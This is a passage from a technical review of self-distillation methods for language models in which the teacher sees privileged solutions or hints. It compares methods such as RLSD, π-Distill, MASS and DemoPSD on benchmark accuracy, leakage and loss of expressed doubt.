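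The theorem proves that the loss has a floor, but not that the student will learn links between questions and solutions. Ordinary training on text has a floor too, because most passages can continue in several reasonable ways, and that floor alone doesn't make a model get worse. References to the missing solution increased in all three versions of the training, most when the student learned only the teacher's top choice at each position and least when training considered only the student's own top choice. This fits the claim that the solution leaks through the teacher's choices, but it doesn't show that the learned links caused the loss of accuracy.

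The proposed remedy, RLSD, uses a verifier to decide whether to reinforce an attempt and uses the teacher only to adjust how much credit each token gets. Tokens that become more likely once the teacher has read the answer get more credit in a correct attempt and less blame in a wrong one. RLSD averaged 56.2, compared with 53.9 for GRPO. This is a large gain for such a small adjustment, which starts at no more than 10% of a token's credit and shrinks to zero by step 50 of 200.

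### Gains that survive without the information

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) got better results with agents that use tools in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*. The informed copy was given the actions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, without its reasoning. Training rewarded the student for completing the task and penalized it for diverging from the informed copy. They also tested π-Distill, in which the informed copy attempts the tasks and both it and the student learn from those attempts. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three runs, on travel planning and two kinds of customer service. None of the methods used airline tasks for training.

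| Training | Travel planning | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Task reward only | 27.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% |
| Task reward and self-distillation | 37.5% | 27.3% | 14.0% |
| π-Distill | 41.1% | 30.6% | 7.3% |

These tests withheld the privileged information, so the improvements are evidence for the fourth premise. But the airline figures are uncertain because there were only 50 tasks and the 14.0% varied by several points between runs. The scores also come from the best stretch of three consecutive checkpoints, which would hide a later decline like the one Yang and colleagues observed.

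The informed copy also gave unusual weight to words referring to the extra information, such as "hint". Penaloza and colleagues added a penalty on these words, but it made little difference to final performance. Citing information the model doesn't have may therefore be a visible side effect of self-distillation rather than the main reason accuracy falls. The task reward probably also helped, since it favors successful attempts regardless of how probable the informed copy rates them.

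Self-distillation made the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, clearly worse on seven search-based question-answering datasets that the models hadn't trained on. The larger model, Qwen3-8B, did better with self-distillation than after imitating the stronger model's full reasoning and then training on the task reward.

### What the teacher reads

Robert and Qader propose that privileged information helps only if the student could reconstruct it when in use. They therefore rank the final answer as the riskiest kind, followed by a full solution, and consider plans, grading criteria and feedback on errors safer. They acknowledge that the evidence only partly supports this ranking. The rule is also hard to apply in advance, because a student that can solve a problem can reconstruct the answer.

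Two comparisons in their review support the ranking. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy gave the teacher a critique that copied the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones. This worked better than giving it a reference solution, by 5.27 points. In *DOPD*, by Yu, Li and colleagues, using the final answer as privileged information led to a score of 59.5 on C-Eval, a test of general knowledge in Chinese, compared with 63.0 for no privileged information and 71.3 for hints about the steps. But *DOPD* used a strong model to teach a weaker one, so this result may not carry over to self-distillation.

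Li, Xue and colleagues compared three kinds of information in self-distillation. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over five models, under two limits on the length of the student's attempt. The last column gives the teacher's divergence from the student before training, averaged over ten models.

| Teacher reads | Change, 256 tokens | Change, 1,024 tokens | Divergence |
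|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 | 0.108 |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | −0.7 | −1.0 | 0.054 |
| Final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 | 0.016 |

Showing the teacher the final answer did the most harm, although it changed the teacher's predictions least. With the longer limit, a correct solution was no better on average than an unrelated one. Adding a long reasoning trace to the solution further increased the divergence between teacher and student, but Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell from 35.3% to 30.8%. A larger divergence therefore does not indicate better teaching.

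The effect also depends on the student. Robert and Qader report that Kaur, Ri and colleagues, in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that privileged information helped models trained to follow instructions but reduced the accuracy of thinking models by up to 17% in relative terms, which would take a model from 60% to about 50%. Li, Xue and colleagues found a similar split. With full solutions and the longer limit, OLMo-3-7B-Think lost 4.7 points and Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost 9.6, while the instruction-following versions of the same models gained 1.3 and 1.5.

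The two studies disagree about the effect of showing the copy the final answer. Kaur and colleagues found that it left models close to where they started, but it caused the largest losses in the table above.

The worst failure was in a Qwen3-4B base model that Li, Xue and colleagues had first trained on worked mathematics solutions. Self-distillation reduced its accuracy from 34.7% to 2.0%. Only 3.4% of its responses then had the required answer format, and the average response more than doubled in length, to about 33,000 tokens. Much of the drop in accuracy may have occurred because the model failed to finish and state an answer, not because it lost mathematical knowledge.

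### Loss of expressed doubt

A teacher model given the solution has little need for words such as "wait" or "maybe". The student may need them, because they often mark the point where a model reconsiders a step. Li, Xue and colleagues found that 31.6% of Qwen3-4B's responses in non-thinking mode contained "wait" before training, but only 18.2% did after self-distillation from a non-thinking teacher given the full solution. Other signs of self-correction fell from 35.7% to 21.0%.

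An ideal teacher would encourage doubt when it helps. If writing "wait" after a mistake raised the chance of reaching the gold answer from 0.1 to 0.4, the token-level formula above would make the word four times as likely. A prompted teacher instead gives the probability that a model that already has the solution would write "wait" at that point, which may be low because that model has less need to reconsider.

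Robert and Qader report that *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, by Kim, Luo and colleagues, found that when a teacher has too much information, it expresses less uncertainty, the student loses the habit of expressing uncertainty, and the student's performance on unfamiliar tasks collapses. Kaur and colleagues found that privileged information also reduces the share of points at which the reasoning could change direction.

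Producing fewer alternatives can hurt a model even when its average accuracy rises. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville found that self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's success rate with one attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered its success rate with the best of 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model became slightly more reliable on some problems but stopped solving others that it had occasionally solved before.

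Doubt words are only an indirect sign of confidence. A model can stop writing "maybe" while its numerical calibration stays the same, and it can write "wait" without checking anything.

### Hiding parts of the solution

In *MASS*, Liu, Delafrooz Noroozi and Madhow (2026) try to make the teacher depend less on one solution. They divide the reference solution into short spans and hide different random selections of them to make several incomplete versions. The teacher rates the student's attempt once with each version, and the student learns from the average of the resulting distributions. If the teacher gives "Let" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 with three versions, the target is 0.7.

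The student follows the average less closely where its gap to the target is small compared with the disagreement between versions. The method also learns to hide the most influential spans more often. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, with 12 attempts per problem.

| Model | Untrained | Self-distillation | RLSD | MASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0 | 41.2 | 44.9 | 46.4 |
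| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 62.7 | 65.3 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.0 | 69.0 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 61.3 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 68.1 |

MASS also kept scores from falling on tests outside mathematics. On GPQA, ordinary self-distillation lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 57.7 to 54.8, while MASS raised it to 58.3. Use of doubt words kept falling under ordinary self-distillation but dipped only slightly under MASS before recovering.

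On one competition, Qwen3-4B scored 68.3 with ordinary self-distillation, 70.8 with masking alone and 73.9 with both additions. Masking alone accounts for less than half of the gain. Each competition has only 30 problems, so a few problems can move a score by several points.

The theory behind MASS doesn't prove that it prevents leakage. Liu and colleagues show that averaging removes the variation caused by which spans were hidden, but ordinary self-distillation hides nothing, so it has no such variation. The averaged target still depends on the one solution in the dataset. Better evidence is that averaging over several masks considerably raised the probability the teacher assigned to a different correct solution, while a single mask barely raised it.

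The baseline is also uncertain. Ordinary self-distillation raised Qwen3-4B by 1.5 points here but lowered it by 1.4 or 4.4 points in the experiments of Li, Xue and colleagues, who also trained on about 30,000 OpenThoughts problems. The choice of checkpoint could explain some of this difference, since self-distillation peaked early in Liu and colleagues' published training curves.

### Following the teacher less where it disagrees

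*DemoPSD* keeps the whole solution in view and changes how closely the student follows the teacher. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, assume that a large disagreement between the two means that the privileged information has influenced the teacher too much. At each position, they replace the teacher's distribution with a blend:

$$p_{\text{target}}(v) \propto p_T(v)^{1-\alpha_t}\, p_S(v)^{\alpha_t}$$

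The weight $\alpha_t$ grows with the disagreement but never exceeds 0.15. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives one of them a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.1. Even at the maximum weight, the blend lowers the target for that token only from 0.90 to 0.82. In training, the average weight was between 0.03 and 0.06.

The privileged information was a correct attempt written by the student itself, so the gold answer was used only to decide which attempts were correct. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions in four sciences and compared DemoPSD with GRPO and SDPO, a version of self-distillation that follows the teacher fully. The GPQA column covers biology, chemistry and physics questions not used in training.

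| Training | Average accuracy | Best of 16 attempts | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.5 | 75.4 | – |
| SDPO | 63.4 | 79.3 | 46.5 |
| DemoPSD | 65.1 | 82.1 | 54.4 |

The GPQA results matter most because the questions are unlike those in training. SDPO's chemistry score on GPQA fell from 40.5 early in training to 28.6 at the end, while DemoPSD's scores stayed stable. DemoPSD also kept the entropy of the model's predictions 33% to 98% higher. But Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that a model can have high entropy and still produce few distinct solutions, so DemoPSD's higher success rate over 16 attempts is better evidence than entropy that the model can still produce different solutions.

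The lead over SDPO in average accuracy is less secure. The setting that controls how quickly $\alpha_t$ grows has a different value for each science, and the reported scores come from the best value tried. With the worst value in each science, the lead shrinks from 1.7 points to 0.4.

Li, Shi and colleagues also prove that DemoPSD reduces leakage, but they define leakage as the squared difference between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities, scaled by $(1-\alpha_t)^2$. Any positive $\alpha_t$ lowers this quantity, and because $\alpha_t$ is limited to 0.15, the reduction is at most 28%. Under this definition, useful corrections count as leakage just as shortcuts do. If the student has made a mistake and the teacher strongly prefers the right next step, DemoPSD weakens that correction too.
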